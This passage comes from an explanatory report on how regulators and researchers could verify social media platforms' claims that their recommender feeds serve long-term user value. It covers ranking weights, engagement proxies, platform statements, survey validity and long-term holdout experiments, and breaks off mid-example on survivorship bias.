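# External verification of platform claims to optimise long-term user value

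## Background: feeds, proxies and long-term user value

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user of an online service sees. Recommender systems fill the main feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X, and the companies that run them often say they tune these feeds to what people value over time as well as to clicks and time spent. The evidence for these claims comes from the companies' own measurements of their users. External verification is the attempt by regulators, auditors, researchers, journalists or courts to check the claims from outside. What there is to check depends on how a platform builds its feed and where it uses easily counted proxies for things that are hard to measure.

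### How a platform ranks a feed

Platforms usually build a feed in four stages, according to *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), an expert-group report from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a US technology-policy centre. The platform first removes items that break its rules. A quick, rough search then narrows a pool of up to billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates that the user might want. Ranking gives each candidate a score, and a last step adjusts the order, for instance so that one author does not fill the screen. On X, a single request gathers a few thousand posts, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's reading of the code that X released in August 2026.

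The score is a sum. A model trained on past behaviour estimates, for each candidate, the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, share it, report it and so on. The company gives every action a weight, multiplies each probability by its weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ weight(action) × P(action)

X (2026) gives this formula in its code documentation, with negative weights for blocking, muting and reporting. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Narayanan 2023, Knight First Amendment Institute) concludes that the similarities between the big platforms' ranking systems far outweigh the differences. In some systems, a neural network produces the score directly. The company still sets weights, but it applies them to the past behaviour the network learns from, with one value for a like and another for a follow.

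Suppose two posts compete for the top of one user's feed. Post A explains a new tax rule, and Post B mocks people who vote for another party. The weights below are four of those in X's August 2026 code, and the probabilities are hypothetical. X keeps revising the weights. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's running commentary on the code, reports that the weight for a like was 0.708 by December.

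| Action | Weight | Probability, post A | Adds to A | Probability, post B | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.06 | 0.300 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.004 | 0.080 | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| Report | −234 | 0 | 0 | 0.0002 | −0.047 |
| **Score** | | | **0.180** | | **0.313** |

Post B goes on top, almost entirely because of replies, although this user is more than twice as likely to like post A and twice as likely to pass on its link. Now cut the reply weight from 5 to 2. Post A scores 0.150, post B scores 0.133, and the order flips. The user's predicted behaviour is the same in both cases. (The weights multiply this user's predicted probabilities, and have nothing to do with how many likes or reports a post has already collected. The weight on reports is so large partly because reports are so rare.)

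### A/B tests and the pull of the short run

To find out whether 2 is a better weight than 5, a company runs an A/B test, which compares a random group of users given the new version with a second random group kept on the old one. Because the groups are random, any difference too large to be luck comes from the change. The team then keeps the change, drops it or tests further. Moehring and colleagues report that large platforms may run thousands or tens of thousands of such tests a year, many lasting days or weeks.

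Finding out what keeps people using a platform for a year takes a year, and in that time the company may have made dozens or hundreds of other changes to its ranking. A team therefore needs a metric that changes within weeks. Engagement meets this need, and consists of recorded actions such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time. It can also be measured for every item shown, whereas Narayanan points out that nobody has a good way to connect a single choice of post with its effect on the user months later.

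Money and careers push in the same direction. Advertising revenue grows with the attention a platform can sell, and investors look at it every quarter. Many technology companies also set each team a few numerical targets per quarter or year and may tie pay to them. A change that helps users in the long run can look like a failure on that calendar, since daily minutes may fall well before satisfaction rises. The reverse happens too. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first and lowered it over a year, an example Narayanan gives of the rare long test. A team that stopped counting after two weeks would have kept the notifications. (Some companies guard against this with holdout experiments, which exempt a random group of users from changes for many months.)

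### Proxies and proxy divergence

Engagement here is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a company optimises in place of the thing it wants. Platforms use proxies both in the score that ranks a feed's items and in the metric used to choose between versions of that score in A/B tests. A platform could include survey answers in the score and still choose between versions by daily visits.

Companies do notice when a proxy goes wrong. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them. Uploaders responded with misleading and sexualised thumbnails, so YouTube switched to expected watch time. That was probably an improvement, but watch time is also a proxy. YouTube's own researchers explained in 2016 that they trained on completed views rather than thumbs-up clicks or survey responses because they had orders of magnitude more data on completed views. That is a good engineering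 reason to choose a signal, but it has no bearing on whether the signal measures what the company wants to measure.

In one account of the problem, behavioural economists often model a person as having an impulsive self and a reflective one. Moehring and colleagues borrow an example from an earlier study, in which a party guest empties a bowl of crisps and the host refills it, taking this as a request for more, though the guest had meant to eat better. Much online behaviour is also ambiguous, since people comment both on posts they love and on posts they can't stand.

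Proxy divergence is the value lost by ranking for the proxy when compared with ranking for the thing wanted. Call any complete rule for ordering items a policy, and write V for the long-term user value that a policy produces. For a proxy M,

D(M) = V(best policy) − V(policy that maximises M)

D is never negative, because no policy beats the best one, and it is zero when maximising M gives users the best feed. Suppose that the user in the example would, on reflection, value post A at 3 points and post B at 1. With one slot to fill, the best policy shows A, but ranking by the original score shows B, so D is 2. With the lower reply weight, the ranking shows A and D is 0. Whether a weight harms the user depends on these two values, which the score does not include.

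A proxy can track value fairly well across the posts people see today and still diverge badly from it once a system maximises the proxy. Posts that score high on M for reasons other than value collect at the top of the ranking, and creators learn to make more of them. Nobody knows the best policy, so nobody can calculate D in full. An experiment can only compare the proxy-maximising feed with some alternative. If the alternative produces more value, D is at least the difference between them. If it produces less, D may still be large, because a third feed might beat both.

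The best-known admission that engagement can diverge from what users value came from Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in November 2018. He said on a press call that people engage with content more as it gets closer to what the rules prohibit, and that this seemed to hold wherever the company drew the line (Facebook, 2018). A company note published around the time of the call, which Moehring and colleagues quote, added that people do so "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". For these posts, Facebook's measure of users' behaviour therefore conflicted with their stated opinions. The company responded by reducing the distribution of borderline posts, in effect overruling the engagement proxy.

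The statement has limits as evidence. Zuckerberg gave no figures in it and did not describe the survey, so the size of the effect is unknown. People may also dislike a post without being worse off for seeing it. For example, a reader may dislike a war report and still want to have seen it. Moehring and colleagues dispute Zuckerberg's description of the pattern as "natural", because creators shape their posts to suit what the ranking favours.

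Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarises a related study of X by outside researchers. Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 users on a standard scale of 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism, and scored the posts in each user's "Following" and algorithmic "For You" feeds on the same scale. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts at odds with a user's stated values than posts in line with them. This is good evidence that engagement is a poor measure of what people value. It is weaker evidence about D because, as Bernstein says, a feed that only shows posts in line with a user's values isn't obviously the best one either.

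### What long-term user value means

Moehring and colleagues define long-term user value (V) as "outcomes that align with individual users' deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations". This means how well a service meets the wishes people have for their own future when they stop to think. Users still judge what is valuable to them, but with more thought than they give to most scrolling.

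The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025), a short companion statement, sets out what should count as evidence of long-term user value. It gives priority to the preferences users state directly through settings and controls. Only a fraction of users use these controls, so a platform may fall back on the accounts users follow, on surveys, or on models that predict other users' answers from the survey responses of a few. Engagement alone is not enough. Widespread regret or reports of lost self-control indicate that a design is failing its users.

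The definition deliberately lets each platform choose its own measure, which makes sense for services as different as Netflix and X. But this also lets two companies both say they optimise for long-term value while measuring different things, and a company can pick the measure on which it does well.

Retention, the share of users who are still active after a given time, is the most likely substitute because it also plays out over months. Moehring and colleagues list long-term retention among the clearer signals, which makes sense because people drift away from services that give them nothing. But people also stay out of habit, or because their friends are there. In a 2024 Harris Poll that the same report cites, almost half of Generation Z users reportedly regretted the invention of TikTok, X and Snapchat, yet those who kept using these apps would count as successes under a retention metric.

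Momentary satisfaction is a user's judgement of one item or one session. According to Meta's *Ranking and Content*, the company asks people whether a post was "worth your time" and uses the answers to predict what else they will find worthwhile. These answers are closer to V than clicks are, but a user can find many posts worthwhile without being better off over a year. Narayanan imagines a user who enjoys an app but realises after six months that it has brought no lasting benefit.

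Well-being depends on mood, sleep and health, regardless of what the person wants. Someone who follows an election closely may sleep worse and still stand by the choice, which lowers their well-being but not their long-term user value. Most people want to sleep and feel well, though, so a fall in well-being is usually a reason to suspect a fall in long-term user value.

Content that users value can still harm society. People who consume election misinformation may love it, as Narayanan notes, and still love it after reflection. An ordinary A/B test may also miss the harm, because it assumes that one user's outcome doesn't depend on which version other users got. If a feed harms an election, it harms people in both groups, so comparing them may show no difference.

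### What the company has and outsiders lack

Testing a claim about long-term user value requires logs of what people saw and did, answers from the same people about what they later thought of it, and the ability to give a random group a different feed. The platform company has all three, and it decides which results to publish. Outsiders mostly have only the feed itself. Edelson (2025) writes in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* that nearly everything about these systems except their final output is hidden from the public. Outsiders see only part of that output, because each person gets a different feed.

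Platforms have so far disclosed more about the inputs to their recommender systems than about the results. In early 2025, Moehring and colleagues reviewed the descriptions that platforms publish under EU law and found long lists of signals. Only TikTok and Snap said anything about which signals carry the most weight, and no platform disclosed the metrics it uses to judge its recommender systems or the teams that build them. X has since published its weights. But an outsider with every number in the table above still could not tell whether the user would put post A at 3 and post B at 1, or the other way round.

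Narayanan made a similar point in 2023, when Twitter (now X) first released its formula. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Narayanan wrote that only Twitter knew the answer to one such question, and only if it had run the A/B test. If no team ever ran the test, even an investigator with full access to the company's files would not find the answer there.

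## What platforms claim, and the five parts that can be tested

Facebook, YouTube, X and Pinterest have each said publicly that they rank content for something better than clicks and time spent. Each company has its own name for this goal and its own way of measuring it, and none has published enough for an outsider to repeat the measurement.

### What the companies have said

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". Mosseri, who ran News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the company would predict which posts a user might want to discuss with friends and show those posts higher. He named back-and-forth comments, shares and reactions as signs of such a post. The new score was therefore still based on predicted engagement, and Facebook did not say how much weight each sign carried. According to NBC News'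 *Facebook says big changes are coming to your news feed*, Zuckerberg also changed the product teams' task from helping users find relevant content to helping them have meaningful interactions.

That month, Facebook (2018) told investors that recent changes had cut use by roughly 50 million hours a day. This was about 5% of all time on the site, and daily users still rose from 1.37 to 1.40 billion, according to WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018). The cut works out at about two minutes per daily user. But Facebook made it in late 2017, partly by showing fewer viral videos, before the ranking change that Mosseri announced. The figure also doesn't measure what users gained. HotHardware's *Facebook Rethinks News Feed To Prioritize Interactions With Friends And Family* reported that Zuckerberg expected time on Facebook to become more valuable,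 but Facebook published no measure of that value. Its internal tests, which leaked later, found almost no change in satisfaction and none in well-being.

YouTube bases its claim on surveys. In a 2021 post, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, it defined "valued watchtime" as time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars out of five. YouTube sends out millions of surveys a month, according to Social Media Today's *YouTube Provides New Overview of How Its Video Recommendation Systems Work*. Most viewers still never rate a given video, so the company trains a model to predict the rating they would give, then tests it on survey answers held out of the training data. This is a sound way to check the predictions, but YouTube did not say how many people respond, how accurate the predictions are, or how much a predicted rating counts relative to a predicted click.

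Cristos Goodrow, the engineer who wrote the 2021 post, told Tubefilter (2021) that satisfaction matters most to the system "after responsibility", meaning that YouTube will hold back a flat-earth video even from viewers who would rate it highly. He also wrote in the post that YouTube has seen no evidence that borderline content is more engaging on average, the opposite of what Zuckerberg said about Facebook in 2018. Both may be right about their own platforms, but outsiders have no data to check either claim. YouTube's later statements add little. Its current *Recommendations* page only lists satisfaction surveys among the signals, and in 2025 a YouTube employee explained satisfaction to Search Engine Journal readers as how viewers feel rather than what they do.

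X made the boldest claim and gave the least evidence for it. Its owner, Elon Musk, called "unregretted user-minutes" the metric that matters most. Writing for the watchdog Media Matters, Gogarty and Seavey (2023) noted in *Elon Musk promised to "optimize unregretted user-minutes" on Twitter* that it was unclear what the metric was or how the company measured it. The idea is good because the metric would exclude the minutes people wish they had spent elsewhere, but to calculate it, X would have to ask people which minutes those were.

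The closest thing to a public measurement was a poll in which Musk asked users how their feed compared with six months earlier. Gizmodo reported that 49.5% found it better, 15.9% the same and 38.2% worse. These shares add up to 103.6%, so at least one is wrong, and the poll only covered people who saw Musk's post and chose to answer. In January 2024, Musk instead published total use, a seven-day average of 360.7 billion seconds (about 6 billion minutes), as Robison reported in *Elon Musk's new 'user seconds' metric is another curious chapter* (2024). That figure doesn't exclude time users regretted spending.

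Pinterest says it ranks by "inspired actions", above all saves, rather than views alone. A save is still engagement, though it probably takes more thought than a glance. In *A more positive internet?* (2023), Pinterest supported its approach with a University of California, Berkeley study, which found that active engagement with inspiring content protected young people against rising burnout and stress. The company adds that the content could come from anywhere, so the study concerns what people look at and doesn't test whether ranking by saves produces a better feed than ranking by views. Pinterest published no ranking weights or ranking experiment.

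Pinterest surveys users about "inspiration" and "relevance" to evaluate new models before launch, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*. Fortune (2025) reports that Pinterest's shares fell 26% after its chief executive, Bill Ready, turned off social features for users under 16, a decision he presented as putting long-term well-being before short-term engagement. A financially costly decision is some evidence that a company means what it says, but this one concerned who can contact teenagers, so it is little evidence of how Pinterest ranks a feed.

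Some of the newest statements come from the companies' engineers. *USM* (2024) describes a three-answer satisfaction survey in TikTok's feed and a model trained on the responses. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) assumes that questionnaire answers directly reflect "the user's true satisfaction", which is the point most in need of proof. In *Facebook Reels AI system*, a public description of its short-video feed, Meta promises that videos predicted to provide "more value for you" will appear higher, but it does not define value. Two other Meta publications are far more specific, and one is detailed enough to divide into testable parts.

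### The five propositions

A statement like "we rank for what users find valuable" contains at least five separate propositions:

1. The measure exists, and the company computes it as described.
2. It carries weight, both in the ranking and in decisions about which changes to launch.
3. It is valid, meaning that it tracks what users want on reflection.
4. Ranking by it gives users more of that value than ranking by engagement would.
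5. The gain lasts, and it extends to heavy users and minors.

Any of these can be true while the next is false. YouTube could send millions of surveys a month and give the answers almost no weight. Facebook could give great weight to comments between friends and be wrong about how much people value them. Each part also needs different evidence. For example, source code is evidence about weight but not about validity.

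The proposition about weight is easy to fudge, because a company can "optimise for" something in several places. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, distinguish four:

| Where the measure counts | Usual period | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Goals for a team or the whole company | Ongoing | Daily users, revenue, rule-breaking content seen |
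| Team goals, checked against a holdout group | 6–12 months | Change in posts seen, daily users, quality |
| Launch decisions | 1–2 weeks | Change in clicks, posts seen, quality |
| The formula that ranks each item | Each request | Predicted clicks, predicted quality |

Survey answers may not even reach the bottom row. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that companies often survey users to gauge general sentiment without using the answers to steer feeds directly.

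### One claim, taken apart

In January 2026 Meta announced that it had moved Facebook Reels "beyond metrics such as likes and watch time". Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) argues that models trained only on such signals miss the "true interests" that matter in the long term. To address this, Meta trained a model on survey answers, and it says this model increased engagement, retention and satisfaction.

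Meta describes the measure well. It picks viewing sessions at random and asks users, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", on a scale from 1 to 5. It collects thousands of answers a day, reweights them to account for people who don't respond, and converts each answer to a yes or a no. A small model then learns to predict the answer from the main ranking model's existing predictions. Users who see the question in their feed can confirm that it exists, but they can't confirm the rest of the process. The announcement also omits the response rate and the score at which an answer counts as a yes.

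The predicted answer helps to select candidates and enters the final ranking formula, where a high value gives a video a "modest boost" and a low one demotes it. Meta doesn't say how large the boost is. The company reports that every use of the model it tested and deployed improved its "tier 0" retention metrics. This suggests, though Meta doesn't say so, that retention strongly influenced what it launched.

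The evidence does not extend to validity, which is whether users' survey answers reflect what they want when they stop to think. A gambler who is trying to quit, for example, could truthfully give a poker video top marks for matching their interests. Meta's older rules of thumb for guessing users' interests had a precision of 48.3%, so users agreed with fewer than half of the matches the rules picked. The new model raised precision to 63.2%, and the share of real matches it found from 45.4% to 66.1%. Those gains are sizeable, but they measure only how well Meta can predict survey answers.

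Meta tested the new ranking in A/B tests on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. With groups this large, luck is an unlikely explanation. However, Meta trained the model on a survey and then cited survey ratings as evidence that users were more satisfied. An outcome that the model had not learned to predict would be more convincing, such as whether people were glad a month later of the time they had spent. The test also measured only the effect of adding one term to an existing formula. It didn't compare a feed ranked by survey answers with one ranked by engagement.

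Meta doesn't say in its announcement whether the gain lasts or how long the test ran, and it gives no separate results for heavy users or teenagers. The problems it says it still has to work on include people with little engagement history and bias in who gets the survey.

### What practitioners know

Companies know more about these signals than they disclose. To make some of this knowledge public, Cunningham and colleagues held an eight-hour workshop with 18 people from seven large platforms, the former staff of an eighth, three universities and an institute. The group discussed 20 draft propositions off the record, and the organisers published the results with whatever public evidence they could find for each. The paper records expert opinion, and some of its authors work for LinkedIn and Pinterest, but it is the fullest available account of what people inside the companies believe about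 their feeds.

One conclusion in the platforms' favour is that ranking by predicted engagement, their usual practice, raises time spent and retention compared with showing posts in chronological order. Several platforms told the workshop that they had kept some users on a chronological feed for months or years, and that these users spent less time and were less likely to stay. There is less public evidence on retention. In a 2018 test, Facebook users with a roughly chronological feed spent 3% less time after ten days, and Twitter's long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Both figures measure how much people use a service, and some of these users may have read less without leaving. Engagement predictions also cannot explain the whole difference, because the ordinary feeds in these comparisons had many other terms in their formulas.

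Participants generally believed that platforms could raise retention further by scoring items for quality, such as by marking down clickbait. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and overtaken that of a comparison group. When Facebook removed many quality terms for a random group of users, they were more active after one month but less active after two years. A two-week launch test would have given a misleading result in both cases. But Ravi Iyer, a co-author who spent about four and a half years at Meta, told Hendrix (2024, *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*) that engagement terms still dominate ranking.

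Five of the seven platforms already used surveys about individual items, but the predictions built on them can be weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for roughly 4% of the variation. Survey results also depend heavily on wording. Users rarely give anything below a 4 on a five-point scale, and "worth your time" is a low bar, which may be why YouTube once offered options from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a change it already wants to make. An outsider who sees only the final question cannot tell how many others the company discarded.

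A company that skips item surveys probably can't use an ordinary experiment to show that its ranking improves people's lives. Ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations (SD) over one to six months. An effect in SD is the difference between two groups divided by the normal spread of the outcome. Only the largest platforms have enough users to detect effects this small. Cunningham and colleagues warn against concluding that feeds have no such effects, partly because publishers adapt to the ranking and so change what both groups see. One platform advised that "a narrow scope works", since it is possible to reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but very hard to raise general well-being.

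### Are returning users well served?

Because surveys are this fragile, companies tend to use retention to judge whether a signal is good. *Save, Revisit, Retain*, by Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues at Pinterest, calls retention "a critical objective". The subtitle of *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta (2025), promises to capture "long-term user value", but the paper tests whether users came back the next day. The value of such tests therefore depends heavily on whether people who keep coming back are well served.

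There is a good case that long-term retention reflects value to users. Jonathan Stray, another co-author of the workshop paper, told Hendrix that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it, and that we spend more time on things that matter to us. The YouTube and Facebook results on quality support this, since low-quality content lost its advantage over the months. In a 14-day A/B test, Bakhshi and colleagues boosted videos that a model predicted would make users want to return. Reports of bad content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" clicks by 2.6%, so the videos that bring people back generally seem to annoy them less.

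The same study also contains the best reason for doubt. Bakhshi and colleagues asked users one of three questions after a video: how likely they were to return for more posts like it, how well it matched their interests, or whether it was worth their time. Each question drew between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers. A statistical model predicted next-day use with 78% accuracy without these answers. Adding the answers about returning raised its accuracy to 83%, but adding the answers about worthwhile time left it at 78%. This result fits two explanations. "Worth your time" may be a poor question, as the workshop participants suspected. Or whether people come back tomorrow may have little to do with whether they think today's time was well spent, in which case retention is a poor measure of value.

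(The paper gives the correlation between the answers about returning and those about worthwhile time as 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.75. An interval of this kind should contain its own estimate, so there is an error somewhere, and only Meta has the data to find it.)

People answering the question about returning are also predicting what they will do, which may differ from what they want to do. Someone who wants to quit but expects to fail should answer "very likely". Besides habit, people may stay because they have nowhere better to go or because their friends are there, so a whole group can stay on an app that every member would happily leave if the others left too.

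These objections share the same logic. When a user stays, that shows the present feed is better than leaving, but the platform claims it is better than other feeds the company could have built. Suppose a user would, on reflection, value the present feed at 2 points, a better feed at 6, and leaving at 1, because all their friends make plans in the app. The user would stay with either feed, so retention can't distinguish between the two.

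In an A/B test, both groups have similar friends on the platform and the same rival services to go to, so if one group is more likely to stay, the feed is the reason. A difference in retention between random groups is therefore much better evidence that a feed serves its users than a high level of retention is. But the feed may be keeping people through habit rather than by serving them better.

It is a particular problem with heavy users, who will be back tomorrow whichever feed they get. A test of who returns mostly picks up people on the verge of leaving. Bakhshi and colleagues used sessions per user as their retention measure in the A/B test, and this does respond to heavy users, but it counts as a success when someone who checks the app 20 times a day starts checking it 21 times. (The gain they found was 0.030%, or about one extra session a year for a person who opens the app ten times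 a day.)

A company could help establish whether people keep returning because the feed serves them better or out of habit by asking both groups, some weeks into the test, whether they regret the time they spent. If retention rises and regret falls, the feed is probably serving people better, but if both rise, habit is the more likely cause. None of the company statements above reports retention and regret together.

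## Long-term holdout experiments

A company that says it ranks for long-term value instead of engagement is claiming that one feed beats another. That is easier to test than how good either feed is. Proxy divergence, D, depends on the best possible policy, which nobody knows. But write E for engagement and L for the company's long-term objective, such as a predicted survey answer, and let V(E) and V(L) be the long-term user value of the feeds that maximise each. Then

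D(E) − D(L) = [V(best policy) − V(E)] − [V(best policy) − V(L)] = V(L) − V(E)

The best policy appears in both brackets and cancels. What remains is the difference in value between two feeds that the company can build.

Take the user who would, on reflection, value post A at 3 points and post B at 1. The E feed, ranked by the engagement score, shows B, and the L feed, ranked by the score with the lower reply weight, shows A, so V(L) − V(E) is 2. Suppose there is also a post C, worth 5 points to this user, which neither feed shows. D(E) rises from 2 to 4 and D(L) from 0 to 2, but the difference is still 2. A good result therefore shows only that the L feed is better than the E feed, and both could be poor.

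To estimate the difference, the company would randomly assign users to the two feeds, wait, ask both groups the same questions and subtract one group's average answer from the other's. Both groups should have the same app, ads and safety filters. Engineers should also tune the two rankings equally well, because a poorly tuned engagement feed is easy to beat. Thorburn, Stray and Bengani (2024) argue in *Experiments are the Best Kind of Transparency* that experiments on the platform itself give the most reliable answers to causal questions about feeds, and that only employees and a few academic collaborators can run them.

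Companies rarely publish a direct comparison of two objectives. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) reports one from the job-matching platform Wantedly Visit, which tested a ranking meant to retain users against one that maximised matches between users and recruiters. The test ran for four weeks in late 2025, and its main outcome was whether users left, so it measured retention rather than value. The researchers randomised recruiters but measured users, so one user could encounter both rankings.

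A company needs a control group to tell whether a change to its ranking raised satisfaction. Suppose average satisfaction goes from 6.0 to 6.3 in the year after a switch to L. In the same year, a bitter election may have ended, a rival may have drawn away the least happy users, and the company may have cut the number of ads. If satisfaction would have reached 6.5 under the old ranking, the switch lowered satisfaction by 0.2 points, even though it rose by 0.3 over the year. To measure the 6.5, the company has to keep some users on the old ranking for that year.

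A standard holdout includes users who don't get ranking by L, but it doesn't isolate the effect of that ranking. These users keep the whole service as it was on the first day, while everyone else gets every change the company makes, so the holdout measures the combined effect of a year's changes. If ranking by L adds 0.3 points and a heavier ad load takes away 0.4, the holdout shows a loss of 0.1, and an outsider could wrongly blame L. A popular new feature can also hide the damage from a bad ranking.

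A holdout can test only changes made after it starts. By January 2026, Meta was already using predicted survey answers to rank Facebook Reels. If it started a holdout after that, both groups would have the survey predictions, and the experiment could not show whether adding them had helped anyone. To test that, Meta would have to rank Reels without the predictions for some users while giving them every other update.

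### The Knight-Georgetown proposal

Moehring and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for making holdouts public, and want platforms to run them continuously. The company draws a holdout group that matches its user base in age, region and level of use, and samples extra people from groups at higher risk, such as minors and the heaviest 1% or 0.1% of users. It then freezes the service for the holdout group for at least 12 months. The only changes the group still receives are those meant to prevent direct and immediate harm, such as changes aimed at suicidal thoughts or eating disorders, and only if they don't raise engagement or revenue. The company starts a new group each year so that the comparison doesn't cover an ever longer list of changes.

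During the year, the company tracks at least three kinds of outcome. It measures retention, for example the share of each group still using the service daily after one, six and 12 months. It surveys or interviews people about their satisfaction and their good and bad experiences. It also measures broader benefits and harms, such as well-being or conflict. The company then publishes the aggregate results and the size of the holdout group, and a third party audits the experiment every year.

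Companies would not have to reveal what they had changed. Moehring and colleagues expect the publicity to be enough, because a company that must publish its results will want updated users to be happier after a year than those in the holdout. This is plausible, but the requirement also gives the company a reason to choose flattering metrics and make the holdout look bad.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds Model Bill* (2025) turns the plan into a draft law for US states. It would require platforms to publish each year their metrics of long-term user value and the results for the holdout and for all other users. It defines that value by what users express through settings, ratings and survey answers, including predictions from those answers, and excludes engagement data. In this respect the bill is stricter than the original plan, but it drops the minimum list of outcomes and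 lets each platform choose its own metrics. A state's attorney general would decide how the groups are constructed and set the details of the disclosure. The bill itself doesn't require a new group each year or a margin of error on the published averages.

The best evidence on whether 12 months is long enough comes from *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026), which reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the remaining gap keeps halving each month, a two-week test measures about 28% of the effect, a three-month test 88%, and a 12-month test nearly all of it.

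Some effects take longer to appear. When the music service Pandora varied its number of ads, the effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. When Facebook removed quality terms for some users, the effect on activity changed sign between one month and two years, so a 12-month holdout might have missed the change.

### Two holdouts that companies have published

Moehring and colleagues cite two precedents that each ran for years. Since 2013, Facebook has shown no ads in the news feeds of a random 0.5% of its users. The company assigns each new account to a group with a random code based on its user ID, and the account stays in that group permanently. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) used the ad-free group to test whether people value Facebook more without ads.

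In the spring of 2022, researchers offered users in 13 countries a random sum between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month. Users could only accept or refuse, and some of those who accepted would later get the offer for real, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. From 53,083 answers, the researchers estimated the sum at which half the users would refuse. It was $31.95 for users without ads and $31.04 for users with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Users with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook.

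On the face of it, this is a striking case of time and value coming apart, since people without ads stayed longer but did not value the service detectably more. However, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least $3.18, or about 10%. If ads had reduced the value of Facebook by the same 9.4% as time, the gap would have been about $3.00, and the study could have missed it. (The paper gives the 95% confidence interval for the value without ads minus the value with ads as −$3.06 to $1.25. Its midpoint is −$0.90, while the two medians differ by +$0.91, so the signs are probably reversed.)

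There are other reasons for caution. Four of the seven authors worked at Meta, and a fifth had done so during the research. The real stakes were also small, because only 381 people received an actual offer and 113 completed the month. A high price for leaving might also reflect compulsive use. But Facebook held out a random group for nine years and then asked its members what the service was worth to them, which is most of what the Knight-Georgetown plan requires.

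Twitter's holdout is more relevant to ranking, but its published results do not concern user value. When Twitter introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) compared them with a sample of 4% of users who had the personalised feed. The chronological group had 11.6 million users and the personalised group had 46.5 million, according to The Conversation's *Twitter's algorithm favours the political right, a recent study finds*. Twitter had employed five of the paper's six authors and paid the sixth as a consultant.

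The researchers studied posts by elected politicians in seven countries between April and August 2020 and measured how much more likely users were to see them in a personalised feed. 0% means equally likely, and 100% means twice as likely. In Canada the figure was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives, and in the UK it was 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. The main right-wing party gained more than the main left-wing party in six countries, and in Germany the difference was not significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

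This is strong evidence that ranking changes which politicians people see. But the study didn't survey users, so it can't show which group was better off. It also compared personalised ranking with no ranking. Neither company has published a long holdout that compares an engagement feed with a feed built for long-term value.

### How many answers a holdout needs

The effects a holdout looks for may be very small. Outside researchers who altered people's feeds reduced polarisation by 0.03 SD, as they report in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, and an effect on user value may be no larger. To detect an effect of d standard deviations, each group needs this many survey answers:

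n = 2 × (2.8 ÷ d)²

The 2.8 is the sum of two numbers from the normal distribution. The first, 1.96, limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when there is no effect. The second, 0.84, gives the experiment 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size d. Detecting an effect of 0.03 SD takes about 17,400 people per group, and detecting one half as large takes four times as many.

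In the Facebook study, only 2.4% of the survey invitations shown to users with ads led to a completed survey. At that rate, a platform needs 725,000 invitations to get 17,400 answers. It can halve the number of answers it needs from the holdout, to about 8,700, by surveying a very large number of its other users, because nearly all the uncertainty then comes from the holdout.

Suppose a platform with 45 million users holds back 1% of them, or 450,000 people. If 2.4% of those people answer, the platform has 10,800 answers, which is enough for an average over all users. But only about 108 of those answers would come from the heaviest 1% of users, so the platform could reliably detect only effects of 0.27 SD or more in that group. This is why Moehring and colleagues want extra people from high-risk groups. Outsiders also need to see the number of answers from each group, because otherwise "no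 significant difference for teenagers" could mean either that the changes did nothing or that hardly any teenagers answered.

### How a holdout can mislead

Even a large holdout can produce the wrong result if dissatisfied people leave before the survey. In the hypothetical example below, each group starts with 1,000 people, and everyone who remains answers the survey.

| | Holdout | New ranking |
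|---|---|---|
| Happy users | 500, scoring 8 | 500, scoring 8 |
| Unhappy users who stay | 500, scoring 4 | 200, scoring 3 |
| Unhappy users who leave | 0 | 300, no score |
| **Average score** | **6.0** | **6.6** |

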